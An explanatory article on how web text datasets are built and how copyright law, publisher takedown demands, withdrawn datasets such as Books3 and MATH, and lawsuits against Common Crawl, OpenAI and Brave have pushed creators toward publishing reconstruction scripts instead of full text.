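# Copyright pressure on web text datasets and the move from publishing text to publishing reconstruction scripts

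## How text datasets are made and which rights they touch

A text dataset is a collection of written documents that a computer can process. Researchers use text datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and machine translation, and to measure how well they perform. Much of the text comes from the open web, where most writing is under copyright, because copyright arises when an author writes an article, even without registration or a notice on the page. Dataset creators have often published the text they collected as files that anyone can download. News publishers and other rights holders have responded with removal demands and lawsuits, and some creators have withdrawn their datasets. Others now publish a list of web addresses and a program that fetches each page again, so that every user makes a separate copy. People disagree about whether this solves the legal problem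 and how much of the original data users can still recover.

### From web page to dataset record

A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, might find a local newspaper's report on a school closure by following a link or reading the newspaper's site map. It requests the page, and the newspaper's server returns HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. The HTML might include 600 words of article text, along with menus, advertisements and headlines of other stories. A web archive's crawler saves the whole response and the time of capture in a WARC file, the standard format for archived web pages.

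A second program strips out the code and keeps the text. Some clutter remains; the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* gives "next" buttons, "Read more…" prompts and like counters as examples. Cleaning removes these fragments and sometimes also the author's name or the copyright notice, so the finished record may no longer show whose article it was.

Filtering discards whole documents, including garbled pages, explicit material and anything an automated test rates as low quality. Deduplication then removes repeats. If the school report came from a news agency, dozens of sites may carry it, and the dataset creator will usually want only one copy. Removing the extra copies saves computation and may make a model less likely to memorise the article and reproduce it. Creators often merge several collections at the end. The Pile, a training corpus, combines 22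 collections, and some of its documents appear more than once because its creators gave certain sources extra weight.

Some datasets also include labels that their creators attach to each text, such as a topic, a summary, or a question with its answer. The record for the school report might then hold an address, a capture date, the text and a label. The dataset's creator can publish the label freely because it is their own work, but the text is the newspaper's, so publishing it could infringe copyright.

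Because processing web data at scale is expensive, many developers don't carry out the early steps themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that some rely wholly or partly on datasets that third parties have collected and curated. A dataset creator's decision about release therefore also affects developers outside its own laboratory.

### Training corpora and evaluation sets

A training corpus is the text a model learns from. The largest contain trillions of words, and a model trained on 97 percent of such a corpus will usually behave much like one trained on all of it, if the missing part resembles the rest. Repeating a training run exactly requires the exact text, but most users want a large supply of good text and can tolerate gaps.

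Researchers use an evaluation set to compare models, so they all need the same items. The set holds perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand items with known answers. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions about news articles and a model answers 700 correctly, a score of 70 percent. A year later, 100 of the questions are unusable because their articles have gone offline. These were hard questions, and the model had answered only 30 of them correctly. On the remaining 900, the same model gets 670 right and scores 74.4 percent. A laboratory that tests a new model on the smaller set and compares the result with the published 70 percent will therefore overestimate its model's progress. Edited articles can also distort scores, since the stored answer may no longer match the text.

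### Stored copies of the web

The report may also survive outside the newspaper's own site. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. Its archive exceeds ten petabytes, according to its *About* page. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, about 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The crawl's compressed WARC files take up 84.78 tebibytes, and the extracted plain text, in a separate format called WET, takes up 5.84 tebibytes.

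Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the archive usually holds a random subset of each website's pages, so nobody can count on finding a particular article there. News also dates quickly, so a monthly crawl schedule suits it badly. Common Crawl's launch post, *News Dataset Available* (2016), gives this mismatch as the reason for starting CC-News, a separate news crawl that publishes its WARC files daily.

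The nonprofit Internet Archive runs the Wayback Machine, where a reader can enter a page's address and pick a date to see the page as it stood then. Archivarix, a website-restoration company, puts the Wayback Machine's holdings at a trillion saved pages in *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration* (2026). Common Crawl mainly serves people who want to download pages in bulk. Both matter to dataset creators because a dated capture stays the same when the live page changes.

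Website owners can try to keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Two lines are enough to exclude Common Crawl's crawler from an entire site: one names the crawler, CCBot, and the other disallows every path. Another setting asks the crawler to slow down. Common Crawl promises to obey the file, but other operators may not, and the file can't physically block them. Adding the two lines also affects only future visits, so pages that Common Crawl has already saved remain in its earlier files unless someone removes them.

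### Making a copy and passing copies on

Copyright consists of separate rights, and the two most relevant here are the right to reproduce a work and the right to distribute copies to the public. Section 106 of the U.S. federal copyright title, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, lists the two separately and gives the owner exclusive control of both. Different people may own and enforce each right, according to the legislative notes reprinted by the legal publisher Justia. European law similarly distinguishes reproduction from communication to the public, which includes putting a work online where people can access it whenever they choose.

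Saving the school report to a university server is reproduction, and so is saving a plain-text copy converted from the HTML or merging the report into a larger file. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *US Copyright Office report part 3 generative AI training* quotes the Office's view that compiling a training dataset from copyrighted works "clearly implicates the right of reproduction". Compiling one is therefore an infringement unless the dataset's creator has a licence or a defence. Uploading the finished dataset to a public site is a further act that needs its own justification.

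In the European Union, a news article is protected by a press publisher's right in addition to the author's copyright. Article 15 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives press publishers this right over how internet services use their publications online, for two years after publication. It does not cover hyperlinks, very short extracts, or private or non-commercial use by individuals. The author's copyright lasts far longer and is separate, so the exemption for hyperlinks does not settle how ordinary copyright treats links. Neither right covers bare facts, so anyone may record that a school closed in June.

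### Fair use in the United States

Fair use is the main American defence for copying without permission. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, section 107, names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes, and directs courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
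2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Research is one of the listed purposes, but not every research copy is lawful. The House committee wrote in its 1976 report on the section that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that courts must decide each case on its own facts. It also declined to create a specific exemption for educational and scholarly copying. That year, educators, authors and publishers agreed on guidelines that let a teacher make a single copy of a newspaper article for scholarly research but rule out copying that replaces anthologies or compilations. The guidelines set a minimum for classroom copying, so they do not decide what a dataset creator may do, but their drafters plainly saw a difference between keeping an article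 and assembling a collection.

For a dataset of news articles, some fair use factors are likely to favour the dataset's creator and others to weigh against it. A university's nonprofit purpose helps its case under the first factor, and the factual character of news helps under the second. Copying whole articles weighs against it under the third. The fourth may depend on what happens to the copies. A file that stays on a research server replaces few visits to the newspaper's site, but a public file with the full text could replace more visits or harm the market for licences. Courts have begun to apply these factors to AI training.

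### The European exceptions for text and data mining

The European Union instead wrote fixed exceptions to copyright. Its 2019 directive defines text and data mining, or TDM, as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. Member states had to put both into national law.

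| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | The user must have lawful access | The user must have lawful access |
| Opt-out | Has no effect | Removes the permission for that work |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed in secure storage for research, including checks on results | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |
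| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Article 7 does not override them |

Lawful access covers subscriptions, open-access licences and, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the directive), whatever is freely available online. Universities, institutes and research hospitals count as "research organisations" if they reinvest their profits or serve a public-interest mission, unless a company controls them and gets preferential access to their results.

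An opt-out is a rights holder's reservation against mining under Article 4. Under the directive, reservations for material on the open web should be machine-readable, and the recitals mention metadata and a site's terms and conditions. In practice, many publishers use robots.txt, which was not designed for this purpose. For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) held eight interviews with people from European projects. Interviewees described robots.txt files that conflict with the copyright terms on individual documents, and reservations that are lost when the same text appears elsewhere on the web. In the school report example, the newspaper reserves its rights, but another site carries the report without a reservation and deduplication keeps that second copy.

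A project that qualifies for Article 3 may still choose to follow Article 4. PLLUM, a Polish language-model project, did so because it wanted businesses to be able to use the model, even though all its partners are research institutions. Some of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees were unsure whether the exceptions cover training AI models at all.

### Why permission to copy may not include permission to publish

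Articles 3 and 4 permit "reproductions and extractions" (extraction is the equivalent act for protected databases), but neither mentions communication to the public. Article 5 of the same directive, on digital teaching, covers communication to the public, though only within a school's premises or a secure network for its students and staff. The omission from the mining exceptions therefore appears deliberate.

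Article 3 of the European Union's directive lets a university keep its copies to verify results, but this doesn't fill the gap. The recitals leave peer review and joint research to an older exception, which member states could adopt or ignore, so whether an outside reviewer may see the copies may depend on the country. One of the interviewees in Drabczyk and Tarkowski had hoped that the verification clause would justify sharing data for replication, but reported that lawyers considered it too weak. This is second-hand legal advice about a clause that the interviewees described as untested, but universities act on advice of this kind.

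The HPLT project spent six million euros cleaning and deduplicating Common Crawl data to produce 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, it is uncertain whether the project may share the result, so other teams have to repeat the work. Some national versions of the research exception do include sharing rights, and projects work within those for now.

American law has no such gap in its wording, because fair use can excuse distribution as well as reproduction. But courts assess each use separately, so a ruling that a researcher's private copy is fair use does not establish that offering the same text for public download is too.

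### Takedown notices and the choice of release

A rights holder who finds an article in a public dataset often starts by sending a takedown notice to the host, the company or institution whose servers hold the files. The notice is a formal demand to remove infringing material. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 shields hosts from damages over what their users upload if they meet several conditions, including prompt removal after a valid notice. The host can remove the files without a court ruling, and it has little reason to risk its own protection for a user's fair use argument. The uploader can contest the removal with a counter-notice.

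Article 17 of the European directive similarly requires platforms to act quickly on a well-founded notice, but it applies to large commercial sharing platforms. Many datasets are hosted on nonprofit scientific repositories and open-source software platforms, which fall outside its definition and are subject to other hosting rules. In both Europe and the United States, removal ends the host's distribution but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

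In a full-text release, the dataset's creator publishes the text itself. Every user receives identical items, and the creator has both copied and distributed the text. In a link-only release, the creator publishes addresses or other identifiers, labels and code, but not the text. The code usually includes a reconstruction script, which fetches the listed sources and processes them into a copy of the dataset. Running the script is called rebuilding, or rehydration, and whoever runs it makes a new copy and needs a legal basis for doing so. A university in the EU might rely on Article 3, while a company using the same script would have to respect opt-outs under Article 4. A third option, chosen before collection begins, is to include only works whose copyright has expired and text used with permission, either under an open licence or by agreement with the publisher.

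## What rights holders object to, and the datasets withdrawn

Rights holders object most strongly to full-text releases. A newspaper earns money from old and new articles through subscriptions, advertising on its site, and licences that let companies reuse articles in bulk. Someone who downloads the same articles from a public dataset pays the newspaper nothing, and the newspaper usually never finds out.

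### The case against a free public copy

The damage is easiest to see in bulk licences, which publishers now sell to AI companies for large sums. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a deal between News Corp and Meta worth up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. A developer who can get the articles from a free file has less reason to sign. Publishers argue that this is market harm under the fourth fair use factor. But a fair use needs no licence, so a publisher can't prove that a use is unfair merely by pointing to the fee it wanted to charge.

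Rights holders' claim that free copies replace subscriptions is stronger for some datasets than for others. A reader who wants last week's story about a council meeting is unlikely to search terabytes of WARC files that may not contain it. A smaller dataset from a single newspaper, with a headline, author and date in every row, comes much closer to replacing that newspaper's paid archive.

Publishers also object that Common Crawl's public archive gives anyone access to articles meant for subscribers. Many news sites send the full article to the browser and only then run code that checks whether the reader subscribes. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the whole article. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Alex Reisner's November 2025 investigation for *The Atlantic* found millions of articles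 in the archive from publications that normally charge readers, including *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) answered that the nonprofit does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because the newspaper's server sends the text to the crawler as it would to any visitor.

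A published dataset also keeps the copied version of an article after the newspaper changes or removes it. If the report on the school closure names the wrong teacher and the newspaper corrects it the next morning, a dataset creator who copied the page overnight still has the error, as does everyone who downloads the dataset. The newspaper doesn't know who they are, so it can't ask them to update their copies. Common Crawl's archive makes this worse because many developers build on it, and deleting an article there wouldn't remove it from the datasets they had already made. Reisner named three training datasets derived from the archive (C4, FineWeb and DCLM) and counted more than 50 others, which users have downloaded tens of millions of times.

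Judging by their letters, publishers are angriest that free collections supply their competitors. OpenAI reported that filtered Common Crawl data made up 60 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which it later developed ChatGPT. Publishers fear that readers who get a news summary from a chatbot will not visit the site that reported the news. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. For the previous 15 years, the founder's family trust had provided nearly all its money.

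Common Crawl replies that such donations cover a small fraction of its needs and give donors no control over what it collects. It says tens of thousands of academic papers and public-interest projects have relied on the archive, many of them unrelated to AI. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that AI companies have bought the nonprofit, but it doesn't address the text Common Crawl supplies to them. Common Crawl's developers have co-written papers on curating training data, and the nonprofit hosts several AI training datasets, including one for the chipmaker Nvidia, so it can hardly claim that AI developers use the archive only by chance. Skrenta, its executive director, described Common Crawl to Reisner as "just a bunch of dusty bookshelves" and said that policing what users do is not its job.

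### The letters to Common Crawl

Common Crawl keeps a public list of websites whose owners have asked it to leave them out. When it launched this Opt-Out Registry, Common Crawl (2025) said that many users of its data did not know about the legal requests it had received. The registry includes the BBC, *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the Associated Press. One entry, from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, covers more than 900 news websites. Users can check the registry to see which sites have opted out, but listing a site does not remove its content from the stored files.

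On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the association demanded that Common Crawl delete articles when a publisher asks, prohibit AI uses in its terms, and warn users in the registry of refusals that unauthorised use breaches those terms. It also asked for the registry to include licensing contacts, so that anyone willing to pay would know whom to approach.

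Digital Content Next (DCN), another US trade body, went further in June. Its members include the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. DCN's lawyers sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which Tobitt (2026) reported on 9 June in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. DCN demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" its members' protected content, and asked it to remove that content from its existing datasets. DCN claimed that Common Crawl had "flagrantly infringed" copyright by creating and distributing the datasets, and by sharing them with AI companies that it knew were reproducing the articles.

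The two trade groups want different rules. The News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to honour opt-outs properly, whereas DCN objects to having to opt out at all. "Copyright law is not an opt-out regime," its lawyers wrote, meaning that a collector must get permission first. This is broadly right about American copyright, but Common Crawl needs no permission if its copying is fair use. If it is not fair use, a publisher's failure to opt out does not excuse it. In the European Union, copyright is partly an opt-out regime, under Article 4.

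DCN's lawyers also doubted that Common Crawl had carried out the removals it had promised. By their account, it told some publishers that it was complying, and said only after long delays that the cost of overcoming technical problems had prevented the removals. The lawyers are considering whether these assurances were fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations. If they were, publishers would have a claim that does not depend on fair use.

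*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, began writing to Common Crawl in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's attorney replied that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard that their removals were 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete.

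Reisner nevertheless found large quantities of Times and Danish articles in the archive. He also found that no content file had a modification date later than 2016 in the storage system's records. Yet on Common Crawl's own search page, a search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 through 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contain Times articles. Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from the page that its articles were gone.

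Common Crawl denies lying to publishers. It says it cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it responds to a removal request by filtering the addresses out of later crawls and making them inaccessible through its public search tools. It also says a "no captures" result reflects how it generates the index and was never meant as legal confirmation of a removal. According to Skrenta, nobody at Common Crawl ever described the removal work as instantaneous or complete.

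This explains why the file dates had not changed, but it makes the percentages harder to understand. If nothing can be deleted from the files, half of the Danish articles cannot have been removed, and Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the figures came from. The WARC format does not prevent deletion, because an operator can write a new file without the unwanted pages and withdraw the old one. The new file has a different checksum, and the remaining pages start at different positions, so the operator must also correct the index that people use to find them. Researchers who cited the old file would lose the exact copy they used. Doing this across the whole archive would be slow and expensive, which is closer to what DCN's lawyers describe than to Skrenta's statement to Reisner that "You can't delete anything from it."

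Skrenta declined to comment on DCN's letter. His *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), sent to Common Crawl's mailing list that same week, discussed the registry and a proposed standard for stating website owners' preferences but did not mention the letter. Both measures leave it to publishers to opt out. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* points out that anyone can still download the articles already in the archive. Common Crawl has continued its monthly crawls since then.

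### Datasets that creators and hosts have withdrawn

Common Crawl agreed to remove certain publishers' articles and kept the rest of its archive online. Smaller datasets have more often been withdrawn entirely. Some were withdrawn after a rights holder sent a formal notice to the host or the creator, while others appear to have been withdrawn because their creators grew cautious. None of these withdrawals followed a court judgment on the dataset, so none establishes that publishing it was unlawful.

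**Bloomberg and Reuters financial news.** In 2015 Philippe Rémy and Xiao Ding offered researchers two downloads of financial news, about 450,000 articles from Bloomberg and about 109,000 from Reuters. Researchers used the articles to test whether a program could predict share prices from the news. Rémy and Ding later withdrew both downloads over copyright. Both agencies sell news data to financial firms, so it is easier to argue that these free files substitute for a paid product than it is for a general web crawl. After the withdrawal, only people who had already downloaded the articles could repeat the published experiments on the same text.

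In 2015, researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced BookCorpus, a dataset of about 7,000 self-published books, roughly 985 million words, that they had copied from Smashwords, a site where independent writers distribute ebooks. OpenAI trained its first GPT model mainly on this dataset, and Google used it for BERT, another early language model. The writers had published the books themselves and set the price at zero, but the researchers described the contents as free books by unpublished authors. Neither the writers nor Smashwords had agreed to the copying, which also broke the site's terms of service.

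By 2021 the university page that had hosted BookCorpus no longer offered it. The withdrawal seems to have been a precaution, since it is not tied to any known lawsuit or takedown notice. A substitute called BookCorpusOpen remained available. The Smashwords authors had let people read their books for free, which is different from letting others republish them. Newspapers make the same point about articles outside a paywall.

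EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pile on December 31, 2020. About an eighth of its 886 gigabytes was Books3, a collection of books from a piracy site called Bibliotik. In July 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance used DMCA notices to have Books3 taken offline. By then other parts of the Pile were also in dispute, such as subtitles from films and YouTube videos. By 2024 the original site no longer offered the Pile.

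The notices explain the loss of Books3. The rest of the Pile was probably withdrawn more out of caution, since much of it came from sources such as patents and European Parliament proceedings, which no publisher was likely to sue over. People could still find complete copies on file-sharing services, and the original version, including Books3, was still circulating when three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its training on pirated books. EleutherAI and its partners have since released the Common Pile, which contains only text whose licence permits its use for training.

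In August 2024 BREIN, a Dutch organisation that enforces copyright for rights holders, announced that it had taken a large Dutch-language dataset offline. The dataset contained text from tens of thousands of books, from news sites, and from the Dutch subtitles of films and television series. BREIN had sent a cease-and-desist demand to the person offering the files, who complied. BREIN's director said it was unclear whether AI companies had already used the dataset, or how widely. Such a removal matters more for Dutch than for English because developers have far fewer large Dutch collections to use instead.

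Rights holders have also acted against evaluation sets. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in 2021 with 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution. In January 2025 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts datasets and AI models, disabled access to it after a DMCA notice from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company. Laboratories already had their own copies, and a 500-problem subset, MATH-500, remained on Hugging Face, so developers could still report scores. However, the page many papers had linked to no longer held the questions.

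Hugging Face has also disabled *TheGuardian-Articles*, a dataset of articles from *The Guardian*, though its description is still online. A banner on the dataset's page gives a DMCA notice as the reason, without the sender's name or a date. The dataset had 138,235 rows, with columns for each article's address, category, date, author, title and full text. The uploader marked 87,641 rows as complete. An average row held about 980 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 700 words.

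The uploader had released the dataset under the Apache License 2.0, which permits almost any use. The same page listed *The Guardian*'s conditions, which forbid use for large language models, machine learning or any commercial purpose. People can license only rights they hold, so the Apache licence could cover at most the uploader's own work in arranging the rows. A company that relied on that licence would have had no permission to use the articles. The takedown ended access to the bulk file, but readers can still find the articles on *The Guardian*'s website.

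### The New York Times suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft at the end of 2023. The case concerns the training of commercial models, but the newspaper relies on public datasets to show what the companies copied. It told the court that Common Crawl includes "at least 16 million unique records of content" from its websites, and it cited Common Crawl's 60 percent share of GPT-3's training mix. The Mozilla Foundation study of Common Crawl also describes the Times articles in the archive as one piece of evidence in the suit.

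Common Crawl's openness helped the Times, because anyone can count a newspaper's pages in it. A private training set stays closed until a court orders the company to disclose it. The count shows that the articles were available in bulk and makes it likely that the model learned from many of them, although OpenAI filtered the archive before training and may have discarded some.

By early November 2026 the case had reached summary judgment, when a party asks the judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026), the Times, in a filing since unsealed, quotes a Microsoft document about a "doom loop" for the company's content suppliers and the web. The newspaper chose the quotations to support its side, and they are not findings by the court.

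Other publishers have followed, including more than 30 local newspaper companies with a combined 400 titles, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In an earlier case, Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news publishers with more than 400,000 articles between them, alleged that OpenAI's training datasets contained their work. A federal court dismissed the case in November 2024 because they had not shown the concrete injury required for standing. They had sued under the DMCA over the removal of author and copyright information, so the decision did not settle whether copying the articles infringed copyright. It does suggest that a publisher making this type of claim may need to show more than that its work is in a dataset.

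### The newspaper suits against Brave

The suits against Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine, bear more closely on publishing a collection, because the newspapers are suing a supplier of text. *The New York Times* filed in federal court in Manhattan on 2 November 2026. The publishers of the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Orlando Sentinel* and New York's *Daily News* filed a second case the same day.

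Both cases centre on Brave's search index, which holds more than 30 billion web pages. The newspapers allege that Brave copied their articles into the index and sells access through its Search API, which lets other companies' software query the index directly. The Next Web's *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (2026) names five alleged customers, none of them defendants: Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere. The three newspapers cite a 2023 Brave blog post, according to which Anthropic used the service to train Claude 2. They call Brave an AI "fence", meaning a dealer in stolen goods, and put its income from "copying and reselling publishers' work" at more than $100 million.

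They also complain that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name. A publisher can block CCBot by name in robots.txt, but not a crawler whose name it doesn't know. If the allegation is correct, publishers had no workable way to opt out of Brave's collection.

The *Daily News*, *Tribune* and *Sentinel* publishers bring five claims:

- direct infringement, for Brave's own copying and distribution;
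- contributory infringement, for knowingly helping others to infringe;
- vicarious infringement, for profiting from infringement that Brave could have controlled;
- circumvention of technical protections under the DMCA;
- unjust enrichment under New York law.

The circumvention claim could matter for anyone who collects paywalled text. Brave promotes a browser setting as a way to "Bypass Paywalls", and the newspapers list it among the offending products. Common Crawl, by contrast, says it uses no method designed to evade restrictions. Courts may still have to decide whether a script that hides text after the server has sent it counts as a technical protection.

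TheWrap's *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Tech Company Brave* (2026) reports the newspapers' claim that Brave's business may cut into the subscription, advertising and licensing income they rely on. The *Daily News*, *Tribune* and *Sentinel* publishers have more than 32,000 registered issues between them, which strengthens their position because American law generally requires an owner to register a US work before suing for infringement.

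Brave has paying customers, so a university that posts a free research corpus would have a better argument under the first fair use factor. But the contributory infringement claim does not depend on charging money. DCN's lawyers made a similar accusation against Common Crawl, which gives its data away, when they wrote that it knew what AI companies were doing with the articles. A ruling that AI training is fair use would weaken both accusations, because contributory infringement requires someone else to have infringed, but it would not decide whether the supplier's own copying and distribution were lawful.

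No court had ruled on either case by 3 November, and Brave had not yet filed an answer. Its position is known from an earlier dispute with News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, which sent Brave a cease-and-desist letter in February 2025. Brave responded by suing first, asking a court to declare that using News Corp's articles in search indexes that can be licensed and sold does not infringe copyright (Stempel, 2025, *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival*). News Corp announced its own suit in July 2026. It alleges that the "summaries" Brave sells to AI companies copy its articles verbatim or nearly verbatim (Tani, 2026, *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*).

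## The case for publishing the text itself

Despite the takedowns and lawsuits, many dataset creators publish full text. They want everyone to work from the same words, and they want outsiders to be able to search a training corpus for errors and leaked test questions. They also want to spare thousands of teams from crawling and cleaning the same pages. Their best example is C4, a training corpus that was first released as a script and only later as a download, whereas many creators have since moved from text to scripts.

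### C4, from script to download

Researchers at Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and used it to train the language model T5. Their program kept pages that a language detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be English. It deleted lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, then discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Google released the program but not the text it produced. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of running the program at thousands of dollars.

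This was a favourable case for a reconstruction script because the program read Common Crawl's stored files instead of revisiting live websites, so edited and deleted pages weren't a problem. But users had to process an entire crawl to get the text, so laboratories repeated each other's work.

Dodge worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, which put the finished text online with Hugging Face's help. It offered three versions:

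| Version | Pages | Tokens | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| Every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| Every filter | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

The two larger versions let users see what Google's filters had removed. The word list removed less than 8 percent of the pages that had passed the other filters, but those pages held 21 percent of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

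### What outsiders found in the text

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law or politics.

Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which dialect of English each page was in. The word list had removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. They recommended that dataset creators stop using such lists.

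The sources of the text were also unexpected. Google Patents supplied more of it than any other website, and up to about a tenth of the patents were machine translations from other languages. About 34 million tokens came from US military sites. *The New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* were among the 25 largest sources, which is useful to a publisher that wants to know whether Google trained on its articles.

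Leaked test items were a bigger problem for anyone comparing models. XSum tests how well a model can summarise a BBC article in one sentence by comparing its output with a reference summary. Dodge and colleagues found 15.49 percent of the test set's reference summaries in C4, identical apart from capitals and punctuation. A model trained on C4 could score well on those items by repeating a sentence it had memorised. Across the text-generation tests they checked, the share of leaked answers ranged from 1.87 to 24.88 percent. These figures exclude lightly reworded copies, though a match doesn't prove that a model memorised the sentence.

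Publishing evaluation sets in full can also cause leaks, because a crawler may collect a test posted online. Dodge and colleagues found no case in C4 of test questions leaking together with their answers in this way. This is somewhat reassuring, but C4 was crawled in 2019, and researchers have posted many more tests since.

The audit did not measure how much of C4 was under copyright, which would have been the first question for rights holders. Dodge and colleagues thought the corpus probably contained copyrighted text and personal information, but left counting or removing it to future work.

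A laboratory with a few thousand dollars could audit C4 without a public copy by rebuilding the dataset, publishing the percentages it found and keeping the text to itself. A public copy matters more for later research by others. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested Google's filters by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing them with a model trained on C4. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage, the punctuation rule helped more than any other single filter, but it discarded about 30 percent of the tokens. The remaining filters together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7 percent. Penedo and colleagues kept those filters and replaced the punctuation rule with a milder one.

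### One copy, collected once

The article at a web address may change from one day to the next. In *CCFinance*, a project that links archived news to the companies it mentions, Gawronsky (2026) gives the example of a publisher that adds a second company's response to a story after publication. Researchers who collected the story before the change would disagree with those who collected it afterward about which companies it names.

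In Gawronsky's data, 26,897 addresses appeared more than once with a recorded text hash, and 23,779 of them (88 percent) had more than one version of the text. This overstates how often articles change, because the source collection had already removed many duplicate texts, including many repeat captures of unchanged pages. Some of the differences may also be trivial. Even so, a researcher who needs the exact wording can't assume that a second visit to the page will return it.

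Others may be unable to repeat a study even when its source text is public. Gawronsky's sample comes from a publicly accessible collection, but reconstructing it exactly also requires a frozen snapshot with restricted access.

Gawronsky also argues that a shared archive reduces the load on publishers' servers, because several teams can study a page that a crawler has fetched once. Websites often block research crawlers but admit search engines, which send them readers. Reducing server load is a good argument against scripts that visit live sites, but a script like C4's reads from Common Crawl and puts no extra load on publishers. Compared with that kind of script, publishing the full text saves processing.

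*Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) describes extracting articles from 180 terabytes of raw files in CC-News, Common Crawl's news archive. The result takes up about 1.7 terabytes. A social scientist who wants ten years of coverage of one election can search it without processing the original files.

The usual alternative is a commercial database such as Factiva or LexisNexis. Lazzaroni and colleagues object to the prices of these databases and to contracts that forbid research teams from sharing articles with each other. A database may also drop a newspaper when its contract ends, so a later team can't repeat the search. In the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, one of the creators of Infini-News gives a more personal reason. He had had enough of writing scrapers for news sites after doing it for half a decade.

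Hosting the full text also makes it easier to share smaller datasets drawn from it without republishing the text. Each article in Infini-News has a permanent identifier, so a researcher can publish a list of identifiers and others can retrieve the same articles. This kind of link-only release works only while someone keeps the full collection available.

### FineWeb, Infini-News and Fine News

In 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* gives its size on disk as 44 terabytes. Penedo and colleagues wrote that companies treated their methods for selecting training data as trade secrets, and that even the makers of "open" models often withheld the data. They wanted to narrow the gap between private and public knowledge and spare others the cost of preparing the text. Anyone can download FineWeb,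 and each row gives the page's address, its crawl date and the Common Crawl file it came from. Hugging Face masked some details before release, mainly email addresses and public IP addresses.

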